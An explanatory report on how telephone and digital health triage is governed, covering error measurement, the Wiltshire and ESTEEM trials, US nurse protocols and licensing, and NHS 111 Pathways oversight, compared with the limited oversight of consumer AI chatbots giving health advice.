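# Telephone triage governance and the oversight of consumer AI health advice

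## How remote triage works and how its errors are counted

Triage means sorting people by how urgently they need care and what kind they need. Remote triage does this by telephone or on a screen, when nobody can examine the patient. Each contact ends in a disposition, such as "call an ambulance", "see a doctor within 24 hours" or "care for yourself at home".

In most countries, clinicians, usually nurses, triage patients by telephone. In England, callers to NHS 111 first speak to a call handler, who is trained but has no clinical licence. The line triages more than 50,000 calls a day, according to Sexton, Grimley and colleagues in *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* (2025). Symptom checkers are apps and websites that do triage without a human. They ask about symptoms and return possible conditions, a disposition or both. More recently, people have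 begun to use general-purpose models such as OpenAI's ChatGPT for the same purpose.

Licences, protocols, audits, device rules and negligence law developed over decades around health advice from nurses, call handlers and apps. Most of these arrangements do not apply to chatbots. Whether they could depends partly on which errors they caught and missed in the older services.

### One caller, four services

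A 55-year-old man has had a tight feeling in his chest since supper, and it is now ten at night. He is probably not having a heart attack. *Evaluation of the Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score* reports that only 1.5 to 3.6% of people who contact Dutch out-of-hours primary care with chest pain have an acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart muscle. The person doing remote triage has to identify those few patients by asking questions.

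Suppose he rings a Dutch centre and a nurse answers. She first checks whether his circulation is stable and, if it is not, immediately assigns the highest urgency, as *Rationale and design of a cohort study evaluating triage* describes. Otherwise she follows a triage protocol called the Netherlands Triage Standard. A triage protocol is a fixed set of questions and rules that leads from a symptom to a disposition. Software runs the protocol, the nurse decides, and doctors on the premises supervise her. The centre keeps a file of the call, and some services also keep a recording. In Denmark, Graversen, Christensen and colleagues (2020) used such recordings for *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage*, in which doctors listened to 1,294 randomly selected calls.

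In England, a call handler reads the caller questions from a program called NHS Pathways, and the program's rules determine the disposition much more than the handler's judgement does. About 24% of calls go straight to emergency care at this stage. Half go on to a second provider, where a clinician, usually a nurse, rings back and triages the case again with different software. The process is unusually well documented. Sexton and colleagues had the handler's result, the clinician's result, the length of the call and an anonymous number for each clinician, all linked to hospital data on what the patient did next.

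People using a symptom checker answer its questions themselves, and nobody hears if they are short of breath between words. *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* (Nguyen, Meczner and colleagues, 2022), a review co-written by staff of the symptom checker company Your.MD, notes that the tool often has no access to users' medical history and depends entirely on what they enter. An algorithm recommends what care to seek and how soon, and users decide whether to follow the advice. The maker holds any log, which may end once the advice is given. The review found little evidence on whether users follow a symptom checker's advice, and no data on what happens to them when that advice is wrong.

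ChatGPT has no fixed list of questions. The man types what he thinks matters, and the model may ask for more or just answer. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) describes work on models that ask for missing context and recognise when someone may need professional care. Since July 2026, OpenAI has also let American users connect their medical records, which gives the model more background than many symptom checkers have. But the reply doesn't have to include a disposition. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), OpenAI's January announcement of an earlier version, described the product as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". The record is a conversation in the man's own account. If he deletes it, OpenAI clears it from its systems within 30 days.

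### Two kinds of error

Any of these services can make two kinds of error with the man. Under-triage is advising less urgent care than the person needs, which delays treatment. Over-triage is advising more urgent care than the person needs. It takes up staff and beds that others could use, and it exposes people to tests and treatments that carry risks.

Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a service identifies emergencies. Sensitivity is the share of emergencies that it sends to hospital, and specificity is the share of other contacts that it does not send. For example, two services might handle the same 10,000 contacts, including 100 emergencies, differently.

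| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 80% |
| Specificity | 90% | 98% |
| Emergencies sent to hospital | 95 | 80 |
| Emergencies missed | 5 | 20 |
| Other people sent to hospital | 990 | 198 |
| Total sent | 1,085 | 278 |
| Emergencies as a share of those sent | 8.8% | 28.8% |

Service A misses a quarter as many emergencies as Service B, but it sends almost four times as many people to hospital, and more than nine in ten of them don't need to go. Moving from B to A finds 15 more emergencies and sends 792 more people to hospital unnecessarily, or about 53 needless journeys for each extra emergency found. A is therefore the better service only if missing an emergency is more than 53 times as bad as a needless journey. Many people would readily accept that ratio for a heart attack. The choice is harder where the emergency department is already full, because the extra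 patients may delay care for other emergencies in the queue. The comparison also depends on whether B told its 20 missed patients to see a doctor within two hours or to take an antacid and go to bed.

The number of extra journeys for each additional emergency found depends on how common emergencies are among the callers. If 1,000 of the 10,000 contacts were emergencies and both services performed as before, A would find 150 more emergencies than B and cause 720 extra journeys, fewer than five for each additional emergency. A sensible setting for an ambulance line may therefore be a poor one for a website that anyone with minor symptoms can use.

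A single accuracy score hides all of this. In the original example, B gets 97.8% of contacts right and A about 90%, but a service that told every caller to stay at home would score 99% despite missing every emergency. The reported error rate also depends on the denominator, since B's 20 missed cases are 0.2% of its contacts but 20% of its emergencies.

England's two stages look much like A and B. Sexton and colleagues followed 98,946 calls from 2019 and 2020 that had passed through both a call handler and a clinician, and checked which patients attended an emergency department or were admitted to hospital within 24 hours. If "care within six hours" or sooner counts as urgent, call handlers rated as urgent 93.5% of those who later attended an emergency department, and clinicians 80.4%. At a one-hour cut-off, specificity was 65.4% for the handlers' stage and 97.7% for the clinicians'. Unlike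 A's figures, these two pairs don't describe a single setting of the service, because they use different cut-offs. Sexton and colleagues concluded that the first stage could not be recommended on its own because it would overwhelm emergency care, and that the clinician's call-back is essential for re-sorting its results.

That second look can underestimate how urgently a patient needs care. In about 1.5% of all the calls, the clinician chose a disposition less urgent than care within six hours and the patient was admitted to hospital within a day. These patients made up 18.6% of those admitted. Most of them went home within a day of admission, so the errors cannot all have been near-disasters.

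Few bodies have stated how much over-triage they would accept to avoid under-triage. The American College of Surgeons suggests accepting 5% under-triage and 25 to 35% over-triage for trauma patients. Nguyen and colleagues, who cite those figures, found the evidence too limited to propose an acceptable rate for symptom checkers.

### What counts as the right answer

These percentages all depend on knowing which calls were emergencies. Researchers determine this by asking a panel of experts, applying a guideline, or finding out what later happened to the patient.

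In the Danish study, a panel of 24 doctors found clinically relevant under-triage in 3.7% of the calls that nurses took and 7.3% of those that general practitioners took. A panel can judge a decision fairly, based on what the triager could have known at the time. It can also notice that the triager did not ask a question, but it cannot know what the answer would have been. Clinicians also disagree with one another. In a Belgian study that Nguyen and colleagues cite, general practitioners and nurses agreed on the level of urgency in 77% of contacts.

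Triage decisions can be scored against a clinical guideline, but the guideline itself may never have been tested against patient outcomes. When researchers tested ChatGPT Health in early 2026, three doctors used clinical guidelines to set the right level of care for each of 60 written cases, according to Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026). Other teams can reuse such an answer key and dispute individual answers. The Dutch triage standard, however, rests mainly on expert opinion, and Spek, Venekamp and colleagues (2024) noted in *Accuracy of urgency allocation in patients with shortness of breath* that nobody had compared its urgency levels with outcomes for breathless callers. A regional evaluation eventually made that comparison for chest pain. It found that the protocol had a false-positive rate of 83% and underestimated urgency in 27%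 of the patients with an acute coronary syndrome or another life-threatening event. A nurse could therefore follow the protocol exactly, be scored as correct, and still underestimate the urgency of many heart attacks.

Triage can also be judged by what happened to the caller. Spek, Dobbe and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of COVID-19 pandemic on the accuracy of telephone triage*, count triage as accurate when it gives high urgency to callers who turn out to have a life-threatening event and low urgency to callers who do not. By that rule, sending the man with the tight chest to hospital is an error if he goes home by morning with indigestion, though most doctors would call it good triage. Sexton and colleagues list further problems with their own outcome data. Patients get worse after the call or attend for something unrelated, and emergency departments differ in how urgent they rate the same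 patient. Advice also helps to produce the outcome that later confirms it, since a person told to go to hospital is more likely to be found there. Researchers also cannot follow some patients at all. In a prospective study of Dutch chest pain calls, Manten, Melessen and colleagues (2026), in *Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score for telephone triage*, had 1,254 eligible patients and ended up with 280.

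### Written cases and real contacts

Much of the evidence on symptom checkers and chatbots comes from vignettes, which are written patient cases with an agreed correct disposition. Vignette results are not directly comparable with results from real contacts, and two telephone studies suggest how large the difference can be. In *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling* (2008), people posing as patients acted out vignettes in calls to 17 Dutch out-of-hours centres, and no centre detected them. Staff reached the right outcome in 58% of calls and underestimated the urgency in 41%, compared with the Danish panel's 3.7 to 7.3% for real calls.

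Differences in the cases and in how errors were counted make it wrong to conclude that Danish lines are ten times safer. The Dutch cases were of moderate and low urgency, which triage staff are known to handle less well than obvious emergencies. Each set also depended on an answer that distinguished one case from a very similar one, and staff asked, on average, about a fifth of the questions that the agreed standard required. Many real calls don't depend on such a distinction, so a triager who asks too few questions still gets them right. The Danish panel counted only errors that it thought clinically relevant.

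Vignette sets also differ from real calls in case mix. Their designers choose the proportion of emergencies, which is often far higher than the few per cent a real line receives, and any figure that depends on that proportion changes with it. Vignettes present a tidy history, whereas real callers ramble, play down symptoms and use odd words. Gamst-Jensen, Lippert and Egerod (2017), in *Under-triage in telephone consultation is related to non-normative symptom description*, linked missed urgency on Copenhagen's out-of-hours line to such descriptions and to how caller and triager talked to each other.

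Vignettes are still a reasonable way to compare two symptom checkers, because both can be given the same cases, including rare emergencies in numbers that a live sample would take years to collect. But you can learn very little by comparing a chatbot's vignette score with a nurse line's record on real calls.

### How many people ask

The newest count of people who take health questions to a chatbot comes from OpenAI, which reported more than 300 million a week as of July 2026. OpenAI did not say where they live, but the count is almost certainly worldwide, because the company gave 230 million a week as a global figure in January and 300 million would be most of the population of the United States. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) put daily use at more than 40 million people worldwide and separately reported that healthcare made up over 5% of all ChatGPT messages. Digital Health misreported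 the 40 million as American adults.

"Health" in these counts includes lab results, diets and insurance claims as well as chest pain, so surveys are more useful for studying triage. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 American adults in June 2026 and found that 34% had ever used a chatbot for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter had used one to work out what was causing symptoms, and 15% had used one to help decide whether to go to a doctor, the reason closest to triage. In an earlier survey by Gallup and West Health (2026), one American adult in four, or over 66 million people, had used AI for health information or advice in the previous 30 days. In Britain, just under one person in ten uses a chatbot as their main source of health information, according to a government background paper,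 *Information on how AI is used in Health* (2025).

### Where oversight can act

A regulator can demand evidence before a product is released. Under British device law, the requirements depend on the device's risk class. The maker of a low-risk device declares that it meets the rules, while an independent body examines medium- and high-risk devices. The law covers software only if it has a medical purpose.

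When a person does the triage, oversight can also target that person's work through training, licensing, supervision and call monitoring. English data suggest this is worthwhile. Sexton and colleagues found that potential under-triage varied far more with the service and the individual clinician than with any patient characteristic. Among clinicians using the same software, the odds of potential under-triage differed about sixteenfold between the top and bottom of the middle 95%.

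A change to the protocol affects every call at once, whether the change is good or bad. The Dutch chest pain rules went into use without validation, and *Evaluation of the Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score* later found that either of two short risk scores would have reduced unnecessary referrals while being similarly safe. A chatbot has no worker who could be licensed and no list of questions that an outsider could read and correct.

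A service in use can audit its recordings and match its advice to hospital data. Device makers in Great Britain have a similar duty, called post-market surveillance, to collect and act on evidence of harm or poor performance once a product is in use. Regulations of June 2025 strengthened this duty and require makers to look for trends as well as single events.

After advice harms a patient, the incident report, the investigation, the correction and any lawsuit all require someone to connect the injury with the advice and then find out what the advice was. A telephone service can check its own call record. With a chatbot, the patient or family may have to make the connection themselves, from a conversation the patient may already have deleted.

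## Nurse advice lines: trials, protocols and licences

By the mid-1990s, nurses were giving medical advice by telephone in Canada, the United States and Scandinavia. In Britain, patients who rang outside surgery hours generally still relied on a general practitioner (GP), and demand had been rising for two decades. When researchers at the University of Southampton surveyed GPs in 1996, most found it acceptable for nurses to take the calls, but not all believed it was safe. The GPs worried most about missed cases. The same researchers then ran a randomised trial, which Lattimer, George and colleagues (1998) reported in *Safety and effectiveness of nurse telephone consultation in out of hours primary care*.

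### The Wiltshire trial

The trial ran for a year from January 1997 at a cooperative of 55 GPs who served 97,000 patients in and around Salisbury. The researchers paired matching evenings and weekends, such as two Tuesdays in the same fortnight, and randomly chose which of each pair would have nurses on duty. When nurses were on duty, a receptionist passed each call to one of two nurses, who questioned the caller with the help of software and then gave advice, referred the caller to a doctor or contacted the ambulance service. Otherwise, the receptionist passed the message to a doctor, who was often in a car in rural Wiltshire.

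Six experienced nurses handled the calls after six weeks of training. They had to refer all calls about babies under one, and most second calls about the same patient on the same day. Any caller could also ask for a doctor.

Lattimer and colleagues ran an equivalence trial, which tests whether the results of two treatments are close enough that the difference doesn't matter. No trial can show that two death rates are identical, so the researchers had to decide beforehand how large a difference to tolerate. They based the trial's size on deaths within seven days of a call and set the limits at 80% and 125% of the number under the ordinary service. They expected about 54 deaths in each arm and calculated that each arm needed 5,455 patients.

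The cooperative took 14,492 calls during the trial's hours, 7,184 of them on nurse evenings. Nurses handled 49.8% of those 7,184 calls without referring the caller to a doctor. Home visits fell by 23% and visits to the primary care centre by 38%. Across both arms, 125 patients died within seven days of a call, at an average age of 83. The nurse service met the trial's criterion for equivalence because the 95% confidence interval for deaths on nurse evenings, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, had an upper end of 75, below the limit of 83. These figures imply about 58 deaths on nurse evenings and 67 on the others.

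The trial by Lattimer and colleagues is good evidence that the nurses did not cause a large number of deaths, but weak evidence about smaller harms. Under the trial's definition, a service with a quarter more deaths than the old one would still have counted as equivalent. Many of the people who died were very old, and triage could probably have changed the outcome for only a few of them. If it could have done so for one in ten, nurses could have doubled the number of avoidable deaths while raising the total by only 10%, well inside the limit. The researchers acknowledged that their data could not show whether nurses had given advice to some patients who should have been in hospital. They planned a confidential audit of all the deaths and a sample of emergency admissions.

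Emergency admissions fell on evenings when nurses took calls, while accident and emergency visits rose slightly. The published paper described this rise as within the trial's equivalence limits and of no clinical importance. In her doctoral thesis, *A randomised controlled trial of nurse telephone triage in out of hours primary care* (1998), however, Lattimer called equivalence on this measure "uncertain" and noted that the nurses were an additional cost for a cooperative of that size. The published paper also warned that the results applied only to the nurses, training and software in the trial.

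The government began a national nurse advice service, NHS Direct, before the trial's results were published. Three pilot lines opened in March 1998, seven months before the paper appeared, and the plan was to cover England by 2000. According to Lattimer's thesis, the trial informed the development of NHS Direct. However, the Wiltshire nurses worked inside a doctors' cooperative and could pass a caller straight to the doctor on duty, whereas NHS Direct had its own telephone number. Lattimer and colleagues expected many people to keep ringing their doctor if they had the choice. Existing regional health information lines received about 9 calls a year per 1,000 people, compared with 144 at the cooperative. The researchers argued that NHS Direct would succeed only if it was integrated with primary care. NHS 111 later replaced NHS Direct.

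### Work moved from doctors to nurses

If nurses can close half of all calls, they might save a health service a good deal of work. The ESTEEM trial, whose authors included Lattimer, tested this in ordinary daytime practice. *Telephone triage for management of same-day consultation requests in general practice* (Campbell, Fletcher and colleagues, 2014) reports on almost 21,000 patients who had rung their practice to ask for a face-to-face appointment that day. The researchers randomly assigned 42 British practices to have a GP ring the patient back first, to have a nurse with decision software do so, or to carry on as usual. They then counted every contact with primary care or an emergency department over the next 28 days.

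| | Usual care | GP rings back | Nurse rings back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts per patient in 28 days | 1.91 | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Patients with only one contact | about half | 23% | 12% |
| Cost per patient over 28 days | £75.41 | £75.21 | £75.68 |
| Deaths within seven days | 1 | 5 | 2 |

After adjustment for differences between the groups, contacts rose by 33% with GP triage and 48% with nurse triage. Part of that rise occurred because the triage call itself counts as a contact, so a patient who speaks to a nurse and then comes in has had two contacts instead of one. Only 8% of the patients triaged by a nurse had no further primary care contact in the next 28 days and no hospital admission in the first seven.

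That looks very different from the 49.8% in Wiltshire, partly because the two trials measured different things. Lattimer and colleagues counted calls that nurses closed without a doctor, whereas Campbell and colleagues checked whether the patient came back within a month. The callers also differed, since everyone in ESTEEM had asked to be seen, while some of the Wiltshire callers may have wanted only enough advice to last until morning.

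Nurse triage reduced GPs' workload by shifting part of it to nurses. A practice that is short of doctors may find this worthwhile, since the total cost was about the same, but it needs nurses with time to spare. Twelve practices withdrew after randomisation, ten of them from the nurse triage group. Patients in that group were also less satisfied with their care and found prompt care harder to get.

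ESTEEM provides little evidence about safety. Two independent adjudicators reviewed the eight deaths and linked none of them to the trial. The odds of an emergency admission within a week were 31% higher with nurse triage than with usual care, but the confidence interval ran from 17% lower to 107% higher. Campbell and colleagues did not design the trial to detect such differences. They also advised receptionists to exclude anyone seeking emergency care, so the nurses had fewer chances to miss a dangerous case.

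### Why estimates of safety run from 46% to 97%

Neither trial measured how often telephone triage goes dangerously wrong. *Safety of telephone triage in out-of-hours care* (Huibers and colleagues, 2011) addressed this question by reviewing 34 studies published between 1989 and 2009. It counted triage as unsafe if under-triage could have harmed the patient, and the rate of unsafe triage varied widely by type of study.

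| Type of study | Number of studies | Contacts triaged safely |
|---|---|---|
| Real callers, unselected | 10 | 97% |
| Real callers with highly urgent problems | 5 | 89% |
| Simulated callers with highly urgent problems | 10 | 46% |

Much of the gap between the top and bottom rows comes from the mix of callers. A line can hardly under-triage someone with a cold, so if most people ring about minor problems, it will score well even if it handles emergencies badly. For example, if 5.5% of callers have an urgent problem and the line mishandles 54% of them but handles everyone else safely, it still handles 97% of all calls safely.

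Both figures, 89% and 46%, concern urgent problems, so the mix of callers can't explain the difference. Huibers and colleagues attribute part of it to scoring. Researchers fix the correct answer to a simulated case in advance, so they can easily spot any deviation from it. Experts who review a real call may accept a range of decisions, and hindsight can influence them, since problems that sounded urgent often turn out to be less so. The services that researchers called also differed. Six of the ten simulation studies tested emergency departments and urgent care clinics, and only the three most recent tested out-of-hours primary care. Results across the ten ranged from 9% to 100%, so the 46% is an average across very different services and cases.

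The 97% figure is nearly useless for deciding whether a line is safe to ring about a heart attack. The best guide in the review is two studies of real patients with a proven acute coronary syndrome, in which 87% and 79% of contacts were safe. The 46% figure is more useful for finding out what goes wrong in difficult calls than for estimating how many callers come to harm.

Even unsafe advice often does no harm, because most conditions don't deteriorate quickly and worried patients ring again or go to a doctor anyway. In one study in the review, by Labarere and colleagues, about a third of the people told to care for themselves saw a primary care doctor. Estimates of harm depend heavily on the definition. St George and colleagues found "risk incidents" in 0.023% of calls to a nurse line, while Killip and colleagues judged that 22% of calls to an out-of-hours service could have threatened patient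 safety. The review wrongly describes the Wiltshire trial, which found equivalence, as having found a significant difference in mortality.

More recent reviews have not replaced these figures. *A Systematic Review and Best-fit Framework Synthesis of Contributory Factors to Telephone Triage Safety* (2025) still uses the range of 46% to 97%, and notes that with millions of callers, even a 1% risk of harm could affect thousands of people. Fotland and colleagues (*Systematic Reviews*, 2024) cite an earlier review that found no greater safety concern with telephone triage than with face-to-face care. According to that earlier review, nurses and doctors in primary care call centres can handle about half of calls with self-care advice alone, which is close to the Wiltshire figure.

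### Protocols in the United States

Practices, hospitals and insurers run many nurse lines in the United States. Suppose a mother in Ohio rings her paediatrician's number at night because her son has a fever, and the call goes to a nurse in Texas. The nurse opens a protocol for fever in children and asks its questions, starting with signs of an emergency and working down to minor problems. In general, the first "yes" determines the disposition. The nurse then explains how to care for the child and which changes should prompt another call.

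Protocols like this often come from Schmitt-Thompson Clinical Content, a company founded by two doctors. Its web page *The Guidelines* reports that thousands of practices, clinics, hospitals and insurers' call centres use its material. The company revises the protocols every year to reflect new evidence and new recommendations from national organisations. Another page, *Why Schmitt-Thompson*, describes separate review panels for children's and adults' protocols. The panels include triage nurses, primary care and emergency doctors, and the medical directors of call centres. Call centres also comment on the protocols from daily use.

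A call centre can change the protocols to suit local practice, but the company's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives reasons not to. Changing one protocol can make it inconsistent with others, or lead to different advice for children and adults without good reason. But under central control, any mistake the panels overlook reaches every call centre that uses the protocol. Experts review the rules every year, but the only way to establish that the dispositions are right is to compare them with what happened to patients, as researchers eventually did for the Dutch chest pain rules.

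The company's *Office-Hours Telehealth Triage Protocols User's Guide* (2025) describes the protocols as a way for doctors across a health system to agree on how nurses should handle calls, and then to delegate those calls safely. Supervisors can also check a nurse's performance against them. The company lists "documentation by exception" as another benefit, which generally means that a nurse records notable findings and leaves out normal ones. This saves time on each call, but if something goes wrong, a reviewer without a recording may have to assume that the nurse asked about symptoms that the notes don't mention.

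### When nurses depart from the protocol

Nurses sometimes overrule the protocol, which could weaken the protection it offers. The best evidence on the results comes from the regional Dutch evaluation of chest pain calls, where nurses changed the protocol's urgency level in 13.2% of calls and raised it in five out of six of those. Their changes cut the share of life-threatening events that received too low an urgency from 27% to 14%.

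The nurses therefore roughly halved dangerous misses. Efficiency remained poor, because about two-thirds of callers without a life-threatening event still received a high urgency rating. Forcing the nurses to follow the protocol would have made triage more consistent but considerably less safe.

Lowering a call's urgency is riskier than raising it. Clinicians who ring back NHS 111 callers spare many people a trip to hospital, but they also underestimate the urgency of some who are admitted within a day. This evidence suggests that call centres should let nurses raise the urgency freely but require a written reason for lowering it.

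Nurses can also depart from a protocol by skipping its questions, but there are few good reasons to do so. Overruling a protocol is useful when a nurse has heard something its rules don't account for, and a nurse who skips questions is less likely to hear it. In simulated calls to Dutch centres, staff skipped most of the required questions (Derkx, Rethans and colleagues, 2008).

Protocols and clinical judgement seem to work best together. AHRQ PSNet's summary of a narrative review by Wheeler and colleagues, *Safety of clinical and non-clinical decision makers in telephone triage*, reports that error rates were lowest when clinicians did the triage within a robust system, such as an electronic medical record with decision support. The Danish recordings are consistent with this. Nurses with decision software under-triaged about half as often as GPs, but the two groups worked in different services,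 so the software may not be the reason.

### The licence and the state line

A nurse in Texas needs a licence to take calls. Each American state has a board of nursing that issues licences and a nurse practice act that defines what nurses may do. A registered nurse who takes calls must follow that act, whatever the protocol allows.

Telephone advice makes it harder to know which state's law applies. The National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN, 2022) told nurses to follow the practice act of the state where the patient is during the call. A nurse who advises someone in a state where she has no right to practise may be committing unlicensed practice. Before states began to recognise one another's licences, a national call centre might have needed dozens of licences for each nurse.

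The Nurse Licensure Compact is an agreement between states that lets a nurse who lives in one member state hold a single multistate licence and use it in all the others, in person or remotely. Eight states put the Compact into operation in 2000. By 2013 its growth had slowed, partly because it did not require criminal background checks. The state nursing boards redrafted it with uniform licensing requirements, including state and federal checks, and the new version began operating in January 2018. The Compact had 43 member jurisdictions in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the *Nurse Licensure Compact Commission Annual Report* of the ICNLCA, the member states' joint commission.

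Ohio and Texas both belong to the Nurse Licensure Compact, so the nurse can advise the mother at home. If the family calls the same number while on holiday in California, the nurse generally needs a Californian licence as well. California, New York, Illinois and six other states remained outside the Compact in 2026, according to Nurseslabs' *Nurse Licensure Compact (NLC) 2026* (2026). Massachusetts had passed the law but not yet put it into effect. Nurses disagree about joining. In Michigan, where a bill to join had passed one chamber by September 2025, the main opponents included the Michigan Nurses Association and National Nurses United.

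States can still require their own licences. In August 2026 a federal appeals court upheld New Jersey's right to require a state licence from out-of-state medical specialists who treat its residents by telemedicine (News From The States, *Out-of-state doctors need NJ license to treat residents here via telehealth*, 2026). The case concerned doctors, but nurse licensing also depends on where the patient is.

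Call centres can also seek accreditation, which is generally voluntary. A private body, such as the American non-profit URAC, checks a centre's procedures against its own standards. Insurers and hospitals may prefer to hire an accredited centre, but losing accreditation does not in itself stop a centre from taking calls. It is unclear whether accredited centres make fewer errors. In *The quality, safety and governance of telephone triage and advice services*, Lake, Georgiou and colleagues (2017) wrote that research on these services was so diffuse that consistent lessons were hard to identify.

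### What a licence does that a test does not

Nurses must pass an examination to get a licence, which shows that they knew enough on the day they took it. The licence also makes a named person answerable for each call she takes afterwards, and lets a public body investigate her, restrict her practice or stop her from working as a nurse. A general-purpose model might pass the same examination, but it would not hold a licence that a board could revoke.

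Under the Compact, a nurse who works remotely is subject to the practice laws and discipline of each state where she has patients (*What Nurse Employers Need to Know*, the Compact's 2025 fact sheet). If a restriction confines her practice to her home state, her multistate licence becomes a single-state one. Employers can enrol their nurses in e-Notify, a free service that alerts employers to disciplinary action and other changes to a licence (*What Nurse Leaders Need to Know*).

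The power to remove an individual matters because a service's average results can hide large differences between clinicians. The Wiltshire trial showed that a service with six well-trained nurses was about as safe as the one it supplemented, but it could not show whether a nurse who joined the following year would be competent. ESTEEM required only that its triage nurses were qualified, and practices chose nurses with very different levels of experience, according to *The effect of nurses' preparedness and nurse practitioner status on triage call management in primary care*. The English clinicians whose odds of potential under-triage differed sixteenfold may all have met the minimum standard for their profession.

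A licensing board also has to learn that a nurse is making mistakes before it can act. Sexton and colleagues could compare clinicians because their data linked each one to patients' outcomes. A call centre that never learns what happened to its callers cannot make that comparison, and an unsafe nurse there can keep a clean licence for years unless a patient, colleague or employer complains.

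## NHS 111: lay call handlers guided by software

When NHS 111 replaced NHS Direct in England, call handlers took over the first part of the call from nurses. They ask the questions in the NHS Pathways software and bring in a clinician if the case needs one.

The government wanted NHS 111 to make urgent care easier to reach. *Evaluation of NHS 111 pilot sites* (Turner, O'Cathain and colleagues, 2012) describes a plan for one free, memorable number, consistent assessment of every caller and referral to the right service first time. Handlers who read the same scripted questions should be more consistent than nurses who use their own judgement, but they have less clinical knowledge to draw on if the script is wrong. Most of the safeguards on NHS 111 therefore concern the script or how closely handlers follow it.

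### From the first question to the disposition

If the 55-year-old man with the tight chest rings 111, the handler begins with Module 0, a short set of questions about consciousness, breathing, choking and fits. Module 0 also has quick routes for conditions that callers often name themselves, such as a heart attack, a stroke or a severe allergic reaction. Callers who name their condition tend to be right, according to NHS England's *How it works*. A serious enough answer triggers an ambulance without further triage questions.

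The man says that his chest has felt tight since supper but does not mention a heart attack, so the handler moves on to Module 1. Her screen shows a picture of a body matched to the patient's age and sex, and she selects a pathway for his main or worst symptom. Each answer then determines the next question. If a caller cannot say which symptom is worst, the handler should ask a clinician for advice.

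Module 0 does not rule out every life-threatening condition, so Module 1 also starts with the most dangerous possibilities and works down. In general, callers who are asked more questions have milder symptoms.

Once the caller's answers have led to a disposition, the handler searches a database called the Directory of Services for a suitable local service, and can sometimes book an appointment during the call. A correct disposition is of little use if the directory sends the caller to a clinic that has closed for the night. *NHS 111 Quality and Safety Report*, a review that Durkin (2014) led as NHS England's director of patient safety, found that areas varied widely in the resources they put into keeping the directory accurate.

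Only clinicians can open Module 2. They use it to check a handler's result or to continue a call that has become too complex for the handler.

Pathways does not produce a diagnosis. It is cautious because a caller reaches a mild disposition only after getting past every question that leads to a more urgent one. Sexton and colleagues cite a study by Lewis and colleagues as evidence of this caution. In that study, fewer than 70% of the people whom triage referred to an ambulance or an emergency department went on to attend an emergency department. But 11% of those advised to care for themselves also attended within 48 hours, and 37% of those who attended were admitted to hospital, or about one in 25 of everyone given self-care advice. Some of them may have got worse after the call. Others may have had a dangerous symptom that was never mentioned, so the cautious rules could not take it into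 account.

### Writing and changing the questions

Nurses, paramedics and doctors, all professionally registered, write the content of Pathways. Every call therefore still relies on the decisions of licensed clinicians, but they made those decisions long before the call.

A separate group of senior clinicians, hosted by the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP), scrutinises their work. RCGP's *NHS pathways national clinical governance group* lists faster resuscitation and changes to stroke identification among the developments the group has supported. According to NHS England's *NHS Pathways Clinical Enquiries Management Process*, other members include representatives of the royal colleges for emergency medicine, nursing, paediatrics and psychiatry, and of the ambulance services' medical directors. NHS England, which runs the software, also has a representative, so the group is not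 wholly separate from it.

When a call goes wrong, the organisation that runs 111 in that area (the provider) enters the case in a log that every other provider can read. A case gets top priority if there is a high risk of death or serious harm, the software may be a root cause, and a fix cannot wait more than 24 hours. At least two doctors and two nurses or paramedics discuss each entry.

Before changing a question, the clinicians review the evidence and how the change would affect call length and waiting times for ambulances and emergency departments. They therefore consider under-triage and over-triage together, for the whole country. A few providers then try the new version on live calls. The rest receive it in a scheduled release, and handlers must complete training on each release before using it with callers.

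Some changes to NHS Pathways respond to a clinical risk, while others correct how people use the screen. NHS England's *NHS Pathways system update clinical release note release 47.2.0* describes a new question about whether an unconscious or fitting patient had collapsed during sport or exercise. A "yes" generally leads to resuscitation instructions and the most urgent category of ambulance. NHS England's *NHS Pathways system update clinical release note release 49.2.0* describes reversing a list of primary care timeframes to stop clinicians from choosing the shortest one just because it came first. A reviewer would be unlikely to notice that habit from a single call.

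In 2014 the arrangements were too slow. The oversight group met every six months, to fit two main releases a year, while most local 111 groups met monthly. Durkin judged that call volume had made the oversight group's task roughly ten times larger than it was originally. The Pathways team had many vacant posts and took longer to get to less urgent problems around each release. Durkin wanted providers to be able to see one another's reported problems, which the shared log now allows.

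### A licence for the organisation

The Pathways licence names an organisation, unlike a nurse's licence, which names a person. Each provider signs a Pathways licence with the Secretary of State for Health and Social Care, as does each company whose call centre software contains Pathways. NHS England's *NHS Pathways is a Class 1 medical device* sets out the conditions for using Pathways, which require handlers and clinicians to complete the training, gain accredited status and take part in continuing checks on their work. Pathways is a medical device in Class I, the lowest risk class, but the licence sets the rules for training and daily operation.

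As a licence condition, providers must also arrange for data on each triage to reach NHS England in real time, according to NHS England's *Urgent and Emergency Care Continuous Quality Improvement API*. Providers and the local bodies that commission them can then see the results on a dashboard.

At the time of Durkin's review, handlers trained for six weeks, and audits indicated that their skills kept developing for another nine months. He recommended supervision throughout the first year and found problems in the courses for their trainers. He also proposed a central record of every handler's training and audit results, similar to the public registers of doctors and nurses. Without one, a provider might not learn that a new recruit had performed badly elsewhere.

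Durkin also found that providers and the bodies paying them did not know who was responsible for checking that providers kept to their licences, partly because the licence was so hard to follow. NHS England now makes the Pathways team responsible for acting on breaches. Its strongest sanction, withdrawing the licence, would be hard to use. Every 111 service runs on Pathways, so a provider that lost its licence would leave its area without a 111 line until another could take over, whereas a nursing board can remove one nurse without interrupting the service.

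### Listening to the calls

South East Coast Ambulance Service, which handles both 111 and 999 calls, sets out how it audits call handlers in *Telephone Triage Audit and Practice Development* (2025). A handler who consistently performs well has three calls audited each month, preferably one from a recording and two live. Auditors check six calls a month for new staff in their first six months, part-timers and anyone with persistent problems. If live audits are impossible, auditors use recordings instead and check five calls rather than six for these groups.

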